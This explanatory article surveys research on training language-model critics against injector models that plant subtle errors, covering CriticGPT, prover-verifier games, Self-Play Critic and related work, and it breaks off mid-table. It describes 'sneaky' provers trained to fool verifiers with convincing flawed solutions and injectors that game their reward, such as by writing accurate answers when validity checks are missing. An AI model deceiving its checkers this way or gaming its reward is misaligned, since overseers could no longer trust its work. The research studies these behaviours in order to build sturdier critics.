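# Difficulty curricula from an improving error injector

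## Training a critic against a model that plants errors

A critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, such as a solution to a maths problem or a computer program, and judges whether it contains an error. AI developers train critics because language models produce a lot of work that people struggle to check. One way to train a critic is against a second model, the injector, which inserts errors into correct work. The injector earns reward when the critic misses its errors, and the critic earns reward when it catches them. If both models improve together, the critic keeps training on harder errors without people having to write them.

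Models make plenty of errors on their own, but someone has to find those errors before a critic can learn from them, which is slow. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about fifty minutes on each review of ChatGPT's code and still caught fewer bugs than models did. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) describes further problems in mathematics: annotators need expertise to judge a strong model's reasoning, intermediate steps, unlike final answers, have no answer key, and labels that describe one model's mistakes become outdated when a new model makes different ones.

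Planting errors avoids most of this, because each example comes with a label for where the error is and what is wrong with it.

### When people planted the bugs

At first, people planted the errors. To build CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique ChatGPT's code, McAleese and colleagues used a step they called tampering. Contractors edited a subtle bug into an answer from ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had just caught it in code review. They were also told to confirm that a critic missed the new bug in at least one of three tries. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Twice during the months of collection, the team gave the contractors a newer critic to test against, so the difficulty already rose with the critic's skill, although people did the adapting.

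The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the tampered code, and these rankings supplied the training signal. Someone who knows what the bug is can easily tell whether a critique has found it, and raters agreed much more when they had a known bug to refer to. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unmodified answers, the critics did far worse, both on planted bugs and on bugs ChatGPT had made by itself. The critic trained with tampered code also did fairly well on ChatGPT's own bugs, where raters preferred its critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases.

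The planted bugs were still more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to spot. Some of that gap is a selection effect, since the natural bugs in the comparison were ones that a reviewer had already found. But the critic also learned to ignore many types of error that contractors had seldom planted. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) added that the work covered errors that can be located in one place, while real mistakes can spread across many parts of an answer. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert bugs as a natural next step, and thought it quite plausible that the resulting bugs would be closer to the assistant's usual output. The evidence on this since then has been mixed.

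### One round of the game

The basic game replaces the contractor with a trained injector. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) uses whole solutions. Chen and colleagues play the game one reasoning step at a time, which makes it easier to follow.

In one example problem, a shirt costs $40, and its price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. A correct solution finds the final price in two steps.

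1. After the rise the price is $40 + $4 = $44.
2. The fall is 10% of $44, or $4.40, so the final price is $39.60.

The injector receives the problem, the first step and the correct second step. It rewrites the second step as "The fall is 10% of $40, or $4, so the final price is $40." The subtraction is right, but the step takes the percentage of the wrong amount, a mistake many people would make.

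Before the critic sees the new step, a validity check that doesn't rely on the critic has to confirm that the step is wrong. Here the known answer is $39.60 and the altered solution ends at $40, so the error is valid. If the injector had instead written "90% of $44 is $39.60", it would only have reworded the step. A critic would be right to accept that, but without the check the injector would be rewarded for fooling it, and could get full reward by leaving the work correct.

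The critic reads the problem and the solution up to and including a step that may have been altered, writes a short analysis, and then judges whether that step is correct. Some steps are left unaltered, because otherwise the critic could win every time by reporting an error.

**The rewards.** Chen and colleagues use the simplest possible scheme, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

| What happened | Injector | Critic |
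|---|---|---|
| The altered step is not really wrong | −1 | does not see it |
| Valid error, critic catches it | −1 | +1 |
| Valid error, critic misses it | +1 | −1 |
| Untouched correct step, critic accepts it | no reward | +1 |
| Untouched correct step, critic calls it wrong | no reward | −1 |

Both models then learn from their rewards through reinforcement learning. Each model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The next round can use the updated models.

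A popular variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. In the usual form, an attempt with reward *r* gets the advantage (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is its standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO also saves memory because it doesn't need a separate network to estimate the expected reward.

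Suppose the critic judges the altered shirt step four times and catches the error once, a catch rate of 25%. The rewards are +1, −1, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. The successful critique gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training pushes the critic towards what it wrote the one time it was right. Chen and colleagues use a similar method that subtracts the average reward over all samples.

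### What counts as a valid error

The way to check that a planted error is really an error depends on the material. Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school problems with known answers, so a program could check the final results against them. Chen and colleagues had a solver model finish the problem several times from the altered step and counted how often it still succeeded.

Programmers have long checked code with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya et al., 2026) accepts a planted bug if the program still runs and fails at least one test. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang et al., 2026), which works with whole code repositories, requires the target tests to go from passing to failing while other designated tests keep passing, which rules out an injector that breaks everything.

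*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest check. Its injector may change several files at once. The check restores the correct version of one changed file at a time, leaving the others as they are, and reruns the tests. If no failing test then passes, the check treats the change to that file as padding and rejects the whole bug.

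These all show that something is broken, but they can't show that the error resembles one a person or a model would really make.

### Why the errors have to keep changing

A curriculum is an ordering of training tasks in which difficulty rises as the learner improves. A fixed collection of planted errors cannot provide one for long, because once the critic catches an error in four attempts out of four, all four rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that in GRPO the gradient then disappears, apart from a term that keeps the model close to a reference version. The same thing happens when all four attempts fail. In both cases, the group takes as much computation as any other, but the critic learns nothing from it.

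*Search Self-play* (2025) gives an example from outside error-finding, in which one model sets search tasks and another solves them. With a fixed task-setter, the solver's reward rose quickly to about 0.9 and then levelled off. When the task-setter trained as well, the solver's success rate dipped at one point, which the researchers attributed to harder tasks. Joint training also gave the best average score, well ahead of training either model alone. This supports their explanation, since the dip alone could equally mean that the solver was getting worse.

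An injector that keeps learning could supply this moving difficulty for error-finding, depending on what it is rewarded for. In the win-or-lose game, if the critic catches a valid error with probability *c*, the injector's expected reward is (1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c*, which is largest when *c* is zero.

Ideally, the injector improves slowly, moving from errors the critic nearly always catches to ones it catches half the time. The critic learns from these, and the errors it catches half the time become harder. But the reward doesn't favour errors at that halfway point, so an injector that improves too fast may plant errors the critic never catches. The critic's groups then provide no training signal.

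The injector may also find errors that are hard only because they are strange. A solution to the shirt problem that switches to base-12 arithmetic halfway through would probably get past many critics, but learning to catch it would be of little use. In this second failure, distribution drift, the planted errors move away from the kinds that people and models really make. Choi and colleagues observed it in code.

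### Why win rates mislead

The critic's win rate is nearly useless for tracking such a contest because it depends on both models. Suppose the critic catches 60% of planted errors in both the first and fifth rounds. Both models may have improved a lot, or neither may have changed. If the rate drops to 40%, either the injector got better or the critic got worse.

Researchers who evolve competing programs met this problem decades ago. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, bred two populations of twenty rock-paper-scissors players against each other for 256 generations, favouring the players that scored best against their current opponents. When one population played more paper, the other shifted towards scissors, which pushed the first towards rock, and the cycle continued. Each full cycle took about forty generations. The players kept adapting to their current opponents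 without getting better at the game. Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of such relative scores "effectively meaningless". A critic could cycle in the same way, learning to spot sign errors while losing its ability to catch unit errors, until the injector returns to planting unit errors.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against earlier opponents) and global progress (against all possible opponents). A win rate measures only local progress.

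The easiest remedy is a frozen-opponent test, which means saving a copy of one player and measuring the other against that unchanged copy at several points in training. Choi and colleagues did this in both directions, using a model that repairs bugs instead of a critic, and found that both models improved. The injector's bugs became harder for a frozen repairer as the injector trained, and the repairer fixed more and more of a frozen injector's bugs.

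On bugs written by human programmers, however, the same repairer improved early in training and then got worse. A frozen injector is a single opponent with a fixed repertoire of bugs, so doing well against it does not guarantee much about performance on other bugs. Testing against a series of past opponents gives broader coverage, but the results can be hard to interpret. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that irregular cycling and aimless drift can produce the same mixed pattern of wins and losses.

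The critic therefore has to be tested on real errors. Chen and colleagues used three collections of reasoning steps that human annotators had marked as right or wrong, and McAleese and colleagues used bugs that ChatGPT had produced without being asked to. Real errors need the labelling that planted errors were meant to avoid, but a test requires only a small set. Choi and colleagues' main test uses 127 programming tasks, each with a bug from four different sources.

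### Catching an error and repairing one

Much of the evidence about improving injectors comes from code, where the opponent is usually a fixer, a model that must repair the planted bug. The fix rate, the share of repair attempts that succeed, replaces the catch rate in this setting, but the two are not interchangeable.

The fixer is told from the start that the program is broken. Choi and colleagues give it the task description, the broken program and the output of the failing tests, and Wei and colleagues give it the tests its repair must pass. A critic is not told whether the code has a bug, and deciding this is a large part of its job. It can also report a bug in sound code, which CriticGPT did considerably more often than human reviewers. The fixers in these studies cannot make that mistake because they only receive broken programs. A fixer that returns a complete new program, as Choi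 and colleagues' does, can also pass the tests by rewriting the code without locating the fault.

How much test output helps depends on the bug. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, giving GPT-5.2 test output raised its repair rate from 17.3% to 50.4% on faulty programs written by the model gpt-oss-20b. On bugs that people had edited into correct code, the rate was 67.7% with or without the output. Even the runs without test output were repair tasks, so a bug was certain to be present. A rising fix rate is good evidence that a model has become better at repair, but much weaker evidence that it would notice the same bug in code nobody had flagged.

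## Five rounds of prover-verifier training

The most detailed round-by-round record of a critic training against an improving injector is from Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, published in July 2024. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math word problems. The experiment tracked the critic and the injector for five rounds, then tested the critics against attackers they had not trained against. Models have become much stronger since, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

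Besides building a critic, the team wanted a strong model to write solutions that people could check, and used a small critic as a stand-in for a person. Training the model only for correct answers had made its solutions hard to follow. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on those solutions as on less optimized ones. Rewarding the model for convincing a critic would help only if the critic was hard to fool, so the team used the injector to make it harder to fool.

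### The original game

The idea goes back to *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The critic earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while a more powerful model, the prover, earns reward whenever the critic answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. The two cooperate when the right answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover looks for a false argument that the critic will accept, which is close to what an injector does.

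In one toy task, the critic had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find. The critic learned to check the patch at those coordinates.

Anil and colleagues then froze the critic and kept training the prover against it. The critic's yes answers were still always right, and 99% were right when an optimizer searched directly for the most persuasive message. A critic trained with a prover that always cooperated had learned to rely on the prover's messages, and none of its yes answers were right under the same attacks. The test was also meant to expose reliance on a "tell", some feature of the prover's messages that happens to go with the right answer. A critic that learns the tell can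 score well in training without checking anything.

They also proved that the critic has to commit to a strategy first, with the prover then responding with its best attack. If the prover commits first, the critic can adapt to whatever it does, so the prover's best option is to send messages that carry no information. If the critic sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose "always give this answer" and never learn to check anything. Kirchner and colleagues followed the critic-first order, training a critic in each round and then letting the prover attack it.

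### One round in detail

In Kirchner and colleagues' version, one large model plays two roles, set by its prompt. The helpful prover tries to solve the problem correctly. The sneaky prover, which is the injector, is instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and warned that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. Unlike the injector in the shirt example, it writes the whole solution itself.

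The critic is much smaller than the prover. In the main run, its pretraining took about a thousandth as much computation. It takes a problem and a solution and gives the solution a score, which should be higher if the solution is correct.

The team added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT to an existing collection. They split the problems evenly between the critic and the prover, so the two never trained on the same ones. Any solution with a wrong final answer counted as a valid error, and any solution with the right final answer counted as correct, even if its reasoning was bad.

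The critic trains first. It sees correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct ones higher. Because this is supervised learning, the critic isn't affected by silent groups, which are sets of attempts that give no training signal because they all succeed or all fail. The known answer is used to identify the incorrect solutions, and the critic gets the largest correction when it scores an incorrect solution far above a correct one.

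The critic then stays fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning. The team tried three rewards. The one that worked best, signed relative convincingness, subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score to get a relative score. Solutions at or below the average get −1. A solution above the average gets its relative score if its correctness fits the role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't.

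The table shows what each reward would give the injector for four solutions, with made-up scores that average zero.

| Injector's solution | Critic's score | Signed relative convincingness | Correctness-gated | Convincingness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, high score | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answer, fairly high score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer, fairly low score | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
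| Right answer, low score | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

Under all of these rewards, the wrong solution that the critic rates highest always gets the highest reward among wrong solutions. The target is therefore a catch rate of zero, as in the simple win-or-lose game, rather than errors of medium difficulty. But unlike a win or a loss, the score shows how close each flawed solution came to passing, so the injector can learn from the differences even if the critic would reject every flawed solution in a batch.

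The main run also limited how far the injector could get ahead. Each round stopped once the injector's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those solutions then went into the critic's next training set.

### A fresh critic every round

In each round, a new critic started from the same weights and trained for the same amount of time, on the same number of solutions per problem. The prover also restarted, and only the source of the critic's training solutions changed between rounds.

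In round 0, the solutions used to train the critic came from the base prover, the model before any training in the game, so the errors were ordinary mistakes. In later rounds, solutions from the trained provers replaced some of them. Every earlier round contributed an equal share, balanced between correct and incorrect solutions. If the critic of round 3 is harder to fool than the critic of round 0, the reason must be the later provers' solutions, not longer training.

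This opponent pool should also protect against the cycling that Cartlidge and Bullock saw in rock-paper-scissors, because a critic that still trains on old errors is less likely to forget them. OpenAI reports that an exploit from one round no longer convinced the next critic, which forced the prover to try something else. But no run used only the newest prover's solutions, so we can't tell how much the older ones contributed. The team had also tuned the shares for critics of relative size 10⁻³, choosing them partly by whether robustness rose across rounds, so some rise at that size was to be expected. The team did not retune the shares for the other sizes, so the results there are better evidence.

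### Evidence that the critic improved

During training, the injector needed more steps each round to find wrong solutions that convinced the critic. This slowdown might have come from interference between the injector and the helpful prover, which shared one set of weights. To check, Kirchner and colleagues froze the critics from five rounds and trained new injectors against each of them, without a helpful prover sharing the weights. They repeated this with all three rewards and with critics of several sizes.

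The attackers generally needed more steps against critics from later rounds, and larger critics were harder to exploit. At relative size 10⁻², no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against any critic after round 0. At 10⁻³, attackers using two of the three rewards could still break the critics until round 4.

This is a harder test than a frozen injector with a fixed set of errors, because each attacker could search for weaknesses in the specific critic it faced. Two of the rewards also differed from the one used in training. The result still measures only how much computation an attack takes. A longer search or a different method might have succeeded, and the team describes its set of attacks as far from complete.

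The second test used errors the prover made while trying to be right. For each problem, the team took equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover and checked whether the one the critic scored highest was correct. They kept the numbers equal because the helpful prover became more accurate, which would otherwise have made the critic more likely to pick a correct solution by chance. The critics' accuracy rose over the rounds.

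These errors are closer to real mistakes than anything the injector wrote. But each critic judged solutions from its own round's prover, so both the critic and the prover changed between rounds. The critic may have become better at judging, or the helpful prover's solutions may have become easier to judge. A human study supports the second explanation to some extent. 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each, and were faster and more accurate on solutions from later helpful provers. Both explanations could be true, and the attacks on frozen critics are the clearer evidence that the critic improved.

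### Did the flaws become subtler?

OpenAI shows the injector's answers to one problem in rounds 1 and 3. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the injector correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an error that anyone who checks the multiplication will catch. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in that answer is right, so a reader has to reread the problem to find the mistake.

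The samples in Kirchner and colleagues' appendix are less even. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade digresses into the seller's motives and family. A later one, about the cost of paint, gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gives four cans of paint instead of three, and the rest of the solution is consistent with that error. But another solution from the same late stage gives November as having 11 days.

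To measure the trend, the team had GPT-4 rate short portions of the injector's solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low, so the later solutions were mostly sound, with the fault confined to a small part. The errors became harder to detect for the small critic that had to learn from them, though GPT-4, a stronger model, could still find them.

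People also became worse at spotting the flaws, though they still labelled a fairly high share of the solutions correctly. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. The authors warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning would have made people better at the task, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could. The larger study randomized the order but didn't include the injector's solutions.

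Kirchner and colleagues suggest using their injector to produce flawed work for training critics, the job that contractors did for CriticGPT. The samples and GPT-4's ratings make this plausible for grade-school mathematics, but they don't show how often the planted flaws match the mistakes models make on their own.

### When the critic is too small or too large

Training followed much the same pattern with critics between 10⁻³ and about 10⁻¹·⁸ of the prover's size. Outside this range, it went wrong in two ways.

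Training became unstable with a critic of relative size 10⁻⁴, and the solutions degenerated. One prover, asked how old Shawna's father is, filled its solution with repeated phrases about useful notation and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". A critic this small may be unable to tell good solutions from bad, which would let a prover raise its score with text that has little to do with the problem.

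A critic as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that an injector can more easily simulate the mistakes of a critic similar to itself, and so keeps finding new ones. They add that badly chosen training settings could explain the poor results at both extremes.

If the size effect is real, the injector has to be much stronger than the critic, so a developer could not use this method to train its best model as a critic against an equally strong injector. The experiment does not show whether other rewards or more computation would help.

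### Two rewards that worked less well

Under the correctness-gated reward, the injector gets a fixed penalty of −2 for any solution with the right answer and otherwise earns the critic's score. With this reward, the number of steps the injector needed to fool the critic fell from round 1 to round 3 and started to rise only from round 5, so the critic did not become steadily harder to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues trace the problem to style. They trained a very small classifier to guess which of the two roles had written a solution. With the correctness-gated reward, the classifier could easily tell the roles apart throughout training. With the better reward, it could do so easily by the end of the first round, but in the last round it did little better than chance.

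Most of the helpful prover's solutions are right and most of the injector's are wrong. If the two also differ in style, the critic can label solutions by style without checking the mathematics, a problem Anil and colleagues had warned about. The critic then learns little about errors, and the next injector can fool it just by changing style.

The table suggests why the other reward avoids this. Under the correctness-gated reward, the injector can easily raise its reward by making its answers wrong, even if they are unconvincing. Under signed relative convincingness, a solution with a below-average score gets −1 whether it is right or wrong. The injector therefore gains from being wrong only when its solutions are also convincing, which keeps its style closer to the helpful prover's.

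The third reward drops the roles, so the prover is no longer told to insert errors. Its reward is the critic's score, whether or not its answer is correct. As training continues, the prover learns to write incorrect solutions that score well, and its accuracy collapses. The team stopped each round when accuracy fell below 20% and added solutions from all stages of the round to the critic's training data. They call this iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

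Even this made critics harder to fool. The collapse generally took longer to appear in later rounds, and medium-sized critics gained the most. They also improved on the tests with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, but when the team attacked them with the other two rewards, robustness rose in only some cases. People judging the provers' solutions showed no significant change over three rounds, although this result comes from the same flawed pilot.

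A critic can therefore learn something from errors that are a by-product of training a model to raise the critic's score. The reason to use a dedicated injector is that critics trained with one withstood more than one kind of attack.

### What the theory covers

Kirchner and colleagues also prove a theorem about their game. Suppose the critic moves first and the prover always finds the best response. An equilibrium is then a state in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy. The theorem states that the game is at such an equilibrium exactly when two things are true:

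- the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the critic accepts every one of its solutions (completeness)
- the critic rejects every wrong solution that any prover could write (soundness).

The proof assumes that a prover can follow any fixed rule for assigning solutions to problems, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. It also assumes that any solution that fits the prover's role earns more reward than any that doesn't, and that among those that fit, a more convincing solution earns more.

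Real training differs from this because language models sample their solutions at random, can't represent every possible rule, and may never reach an equilibrium under gradient training. The most successful reward also breaks the first condition. Under signed relative convincingness, an injector that writes a correct solution with a score just above average loses almost nothing, while one that writes a wrong solution with a score just below average gets −1. The correctness-gated reward meets both conditions, apart from a technical difference in the range of scores, but training with it went worse. The theorem describes where the game should end, with a critic that no error can fool, but not whether the errors produced before then are useful to learn from.

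The earlier result by Anil and colleagues is fragile too. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that it relies on restrictions, such as requiring the prover to always send the same message for the same input. Without these restrictions, the paper constructs a case in which an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable critic.

The same researchers tried the training method on code. GPT-4o-mini inserted small bugs into correct programs, typically by changing about seven characters, and tests confirmed that the altered programs failed. GPT-4o then argued about each program with a GPT-4o-mini critic. As in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, both models restarted in each of eight rounds and trained on everything from earlier rounds. Every version they tried gave modest gains over a critic trained alone. The best version, which let the critic question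 the prover over several messages, raised accuracy by about 11%.

The bugs in this experiment came from a fixed model, so only the arguments could improve. The experiment therefore tests pooling past rounds, but not an injector whose errors get harder. The comparison also makes the game look somewhat better than it should against a critic trained alone. The training method kept only the cases the critic had judged correctly, which reinforced its tendency to reject programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the critic's guesses with the true labels, the critic trained alone became much more accurate.

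### Separating the solver from the injector

In Kirchner and colleagues' game, making the prover's solutions easy to check reduced its accuracy gain to about half that of a model trained only for correct answers. They call this shortfall the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to remove it by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and make the solution easy to check. In its sneaky role, it must produce a convincing solution with a wrong answer.

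Kirchner and colleagues' injector had only the problem, so it had to work out the right answer, at least implicitly, to be sure of avoiding it. Kim and Lee give their injector the right answer and the solver's full solution. It can build on that solution or write its own, whichever seems more likely to fool the critic. If the solver's solution is correct, the injector can corrupt it, as in the shirt example, and if it is wrong, the injector can make the existing mistake more convincing.

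They ran eight rounds with small, older models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the critic. Both models restarted each round, as before, but the pool favoured recent opponents. Each round's share of the critic's data was twice that of the round before, so the newest round always supplied more than half.

The split worked on accuracy, with the solver getting 57.0% of test problems right and the faithful translator 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, although they note that its prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may account for much of the gap.

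There is less evidence about the critic. The injector needed more steps to become convincing in round 2 than in round 1, but the published training curves stop at round 2. Kim and Lee did not train new attackers against frozen critics or test how well people could check the solutions. In their version of the ordinary game, the injector could no longer match the helpful prover's scores by round 4, even though it too had the right answer, and they stopped the run. OpenAI treats this as the natural end of training, since the critic has won, but it could equally mean that the injector was too weak to keep improving the critic.

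One of the paper's examples shows how the injector changed. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the correct total is 168. Before training, the injector's output labeled today's 126 a mistake and gave 168 as the correct answer, then added another 42 to get 210 and included a claim that the verifier would be "absolutely convinced". By round 8, the injector calculated 126 books for today and gave that as the total. The untrained solver had made the same believable mistake on this problem.

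But the faithful translator's solution from round 8 also stops after calculating 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sound and flawed solutions now differ in little except the final number. Because the faithful solution no longer includes the addition for the critic to check, the critic has to work out the total itself to tell them apart.

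## Self-Play Critic and the effect of mismatched opponents

Kirchner and colleagues' critic stopped becoming more robust from round to round when it was as large as the prover. Self-Play Critic (SPC), which Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, also uses models of equal size. Its injector and critic are both copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The injector turned out to be the weaker player, and the researchers concluded that a critic learns best from an opponent near its own level, but the comparison they relied on changed more than the opponent.

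### A start from human labels

Before the game began, both models learned their roles from examples drawn from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 reasoning steps that GPT models wrote and people marked as right or wrong. Some steps form pairs, one correct and one incorrect, that continue the same partial solution. GPT-4 chose one of five error types, such as a calculation error or a misread condition, and then wrote out how to turn a pair's correct step into the incorrect one. The injector learned to imitate 13,000 of these rewrites.

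A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote long critiques to train the critic. A GPT-4 model shortened them, and Chen and colleagues kept the 21,800 whose verdict agreed with the human label. Training on these critiques raised the critic's accuracy from 62.8% to 70.8% on ProcessBench, a test set in which people labelled steps in solutions by 12 models.

SPC's self-play game needs no manual step-level annotation, but both players started with skills learned from human labels. The abstract's claim that SPC eliminates the need for this annotation therefore applies only to the game itself.

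### Checking a step by trying to finish the solution

In each round, three solver models with 7 to 32 billion parameters write solutions, and the injector rewrites a randomly chosen step in a correct solution. In one example, the original step converts the binary number 1011001 to 1121 in base 4, and the injector changes the result to 11121.

To check the change, the same solver tries to finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as a valid error if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and all attempts from the altered step fail. The 75% requirement removes cases where the solver would probably have failed even without the change.

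This test is indirect because, as *SCAN* (2025) points out, such attempts measure the solver's chance of reaching the answer, which may not reflect whether the step is correct. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a correct step can be labeled wrong if the solver happens to fail every time, and a wrong step can be labeled correct if the solver notices the mistake and repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to look for these repairs and no longer counts those attempts as successes.

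Chen and colleagues apply no such correction, so a single repair disqualifies a real error. The injector is therefore rewarded only for mistakes that the solver fails to recover from, which favours errors with real consequences. The solver also acts as a first, informal critic that errors must get past before they reach the trained one.

The zero-success rule gives less protection against mislabelling correct steps. Suppose the injector rewrites a step in a correct but confusing way, and the solver's chance of success drops to 25%. Four attempts would then all fail about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), and the critic would lose a point for rightly accepting the step. More attempts would make this rarer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns against treating the success rate from a few attempts as the true one, because repeating them could give a different count.

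### What the injector trains on

Chen and colleagues call the injector Sneaky-0 before the game and Sneaky-1 and Sneaky-2 after each round, with Critic-0, Critic-1 and Critic-2 as the matching critics. In each round the injector gets 6,000 new training examples, 2,000 of each kind:

- altered steps that failed the validity test (reward −1)
- valid errors that the critic caught (reward −1)
- valid errors that the critic missed (reward +1).

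The average reward in this mix is −1/3. Subtracting it gives a missed error an advantage of +4/3 and each failure −2/3, before a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. In ordinary play, only about 4% of Sneaky-0's attempts were both valid and missed, so the equal split gives these successes much more weight than they would otherwise have.

The failed attempts were important for training. When Chen and colleagues left them out and trained the injector only on valid errors, the share of its attempts that passed the validity test fell from 21.5% before training to 12.1%. Training on the full mix raised it to 25.4%. The injector trained only on valid errors also produced less subtle ones. Critic-0 missed 19.6% of its valid errors, compared with 32.5% for the injector trained on the full mix.

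An injector can stop producing real errors altogether if its reward doesn't check for them. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to find claims that a source document doesn't support. Without checks on whether the injector's claims were really unsupported, the injector learned to write accurate answers and received full reward for them. None of ten sampled answers contained a real error, compared with nine out of ten with the checks. Chen and colleagues' ablation was milder because it only stopped penalizing invalid attempts, whereas this one rewarded them.

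### When the critic got too far ahead

In the first round, Sneaky-0 played Critic-0. The critic wrote four critiques of each valid error, and the researchers paired a correct verdict with an incorrect one on the same step. They couldn't form a pair when all four verdicts agreed. Critic-1 scored 76.8% on ProcessBench when trained with paired examples and 75.0% when trained without them.

Chen and colleagues then had the two updated models play each other, but Sneaky-1 fooled Critic-1 with only 13.2% of its valid errors. Training on these games together with the data from round 1 lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%, which erased most of the gain from the first round. Accuracy also fell in the version without paired examples, from 75.0% to 71.6%, so pairing was not the cause.

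Chen and colleagues then matched Sneaky-1 with the older Critic-0, which missed 32.5% of Sneaky-1's valid errors. Training with these games produced Critic-2, which scored 77.7%. They compare this to chess, where people learn more from opponents of similar strength.

The match might matter because it affects how often the critic's four critiques include both a success and a failure. If the critic catches every error with the same probability *c*, this happens with probability 1 − *c*⁴ − (1 − *c*)⁴, which is about 43% at Critic-1's catch rate of 86.8% and 78% at Critic-0's 67.5%. Real errors differ in difficulty, so the true shares would be lower, but the closer match should still yield many more useful examples per game. A developer could make up for a low yield by playing more games, though, so low yield alone doesn't explain why a critic would get worse.

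Changing opponents keeps the game moderately difficult without altering the reward, whereas other systems include a target of moderate difficulty in the reward.

### Was balance the reason?

The two versions of round 2 differed in more than the strength of the opponent.

| | Sneaky-1 against Critic-1 | Sneaky-1 against Critic-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid errors missed | 13.2% | 32.5% |
| Rounds of data used | both | both |
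| Critic that wrote the training critiques | Critic-0 in round 1, Critic-1 in round 2 | Critic-0 in both |
| Critic trained on the data | apparently Critic-1 | Critic-0 |
| ProcessBench accuracy afterwards | 72.0% | 77.7% |

According to Chen and colleagues' code release, Critic-2 was made by training the original supervised critic, rather than Critic-1, on the data from both rounds. Their description of the failed version suggests that it continued from Critic-1. If so, it was trained on the round 1 examples twice, which could have caused the overfitting that the researchers suspect.

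The source of the critiques also matters. SPC trains on data collected beforehand, which works best when the critiques come from the model being trained. Critic-2 started from Critic-0 and learned only from Critic-0's critiques. The failed version mixed critiques from two critics, so some came from another model whichever critic it started from. The training formula reweights examples to correct for this, but such corrections become noisier as the models become less alike.

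Round 1 also fits the balance explanation poorly. Critic-0 missed only 20.6% of Sneaky-0's valid errors, so the two were not evenly matched, yet that round brought the largest improvement. If balance explained everything, training would have to go from very helpful to harmful as the miss rate fell from 21% to 13%. Settling the question would require training the same starting critic on the same amount of data from each pairing.

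Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on a related question. They compared an injector that kept learning with a frozen one, and gave both setups the same total amount of reinforcement learning. The critic started with an F1 score of 82.5 on 11 tests. F1 combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

| Injector | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
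| Kept learning | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Frozen | 83.3 | 73.6 |

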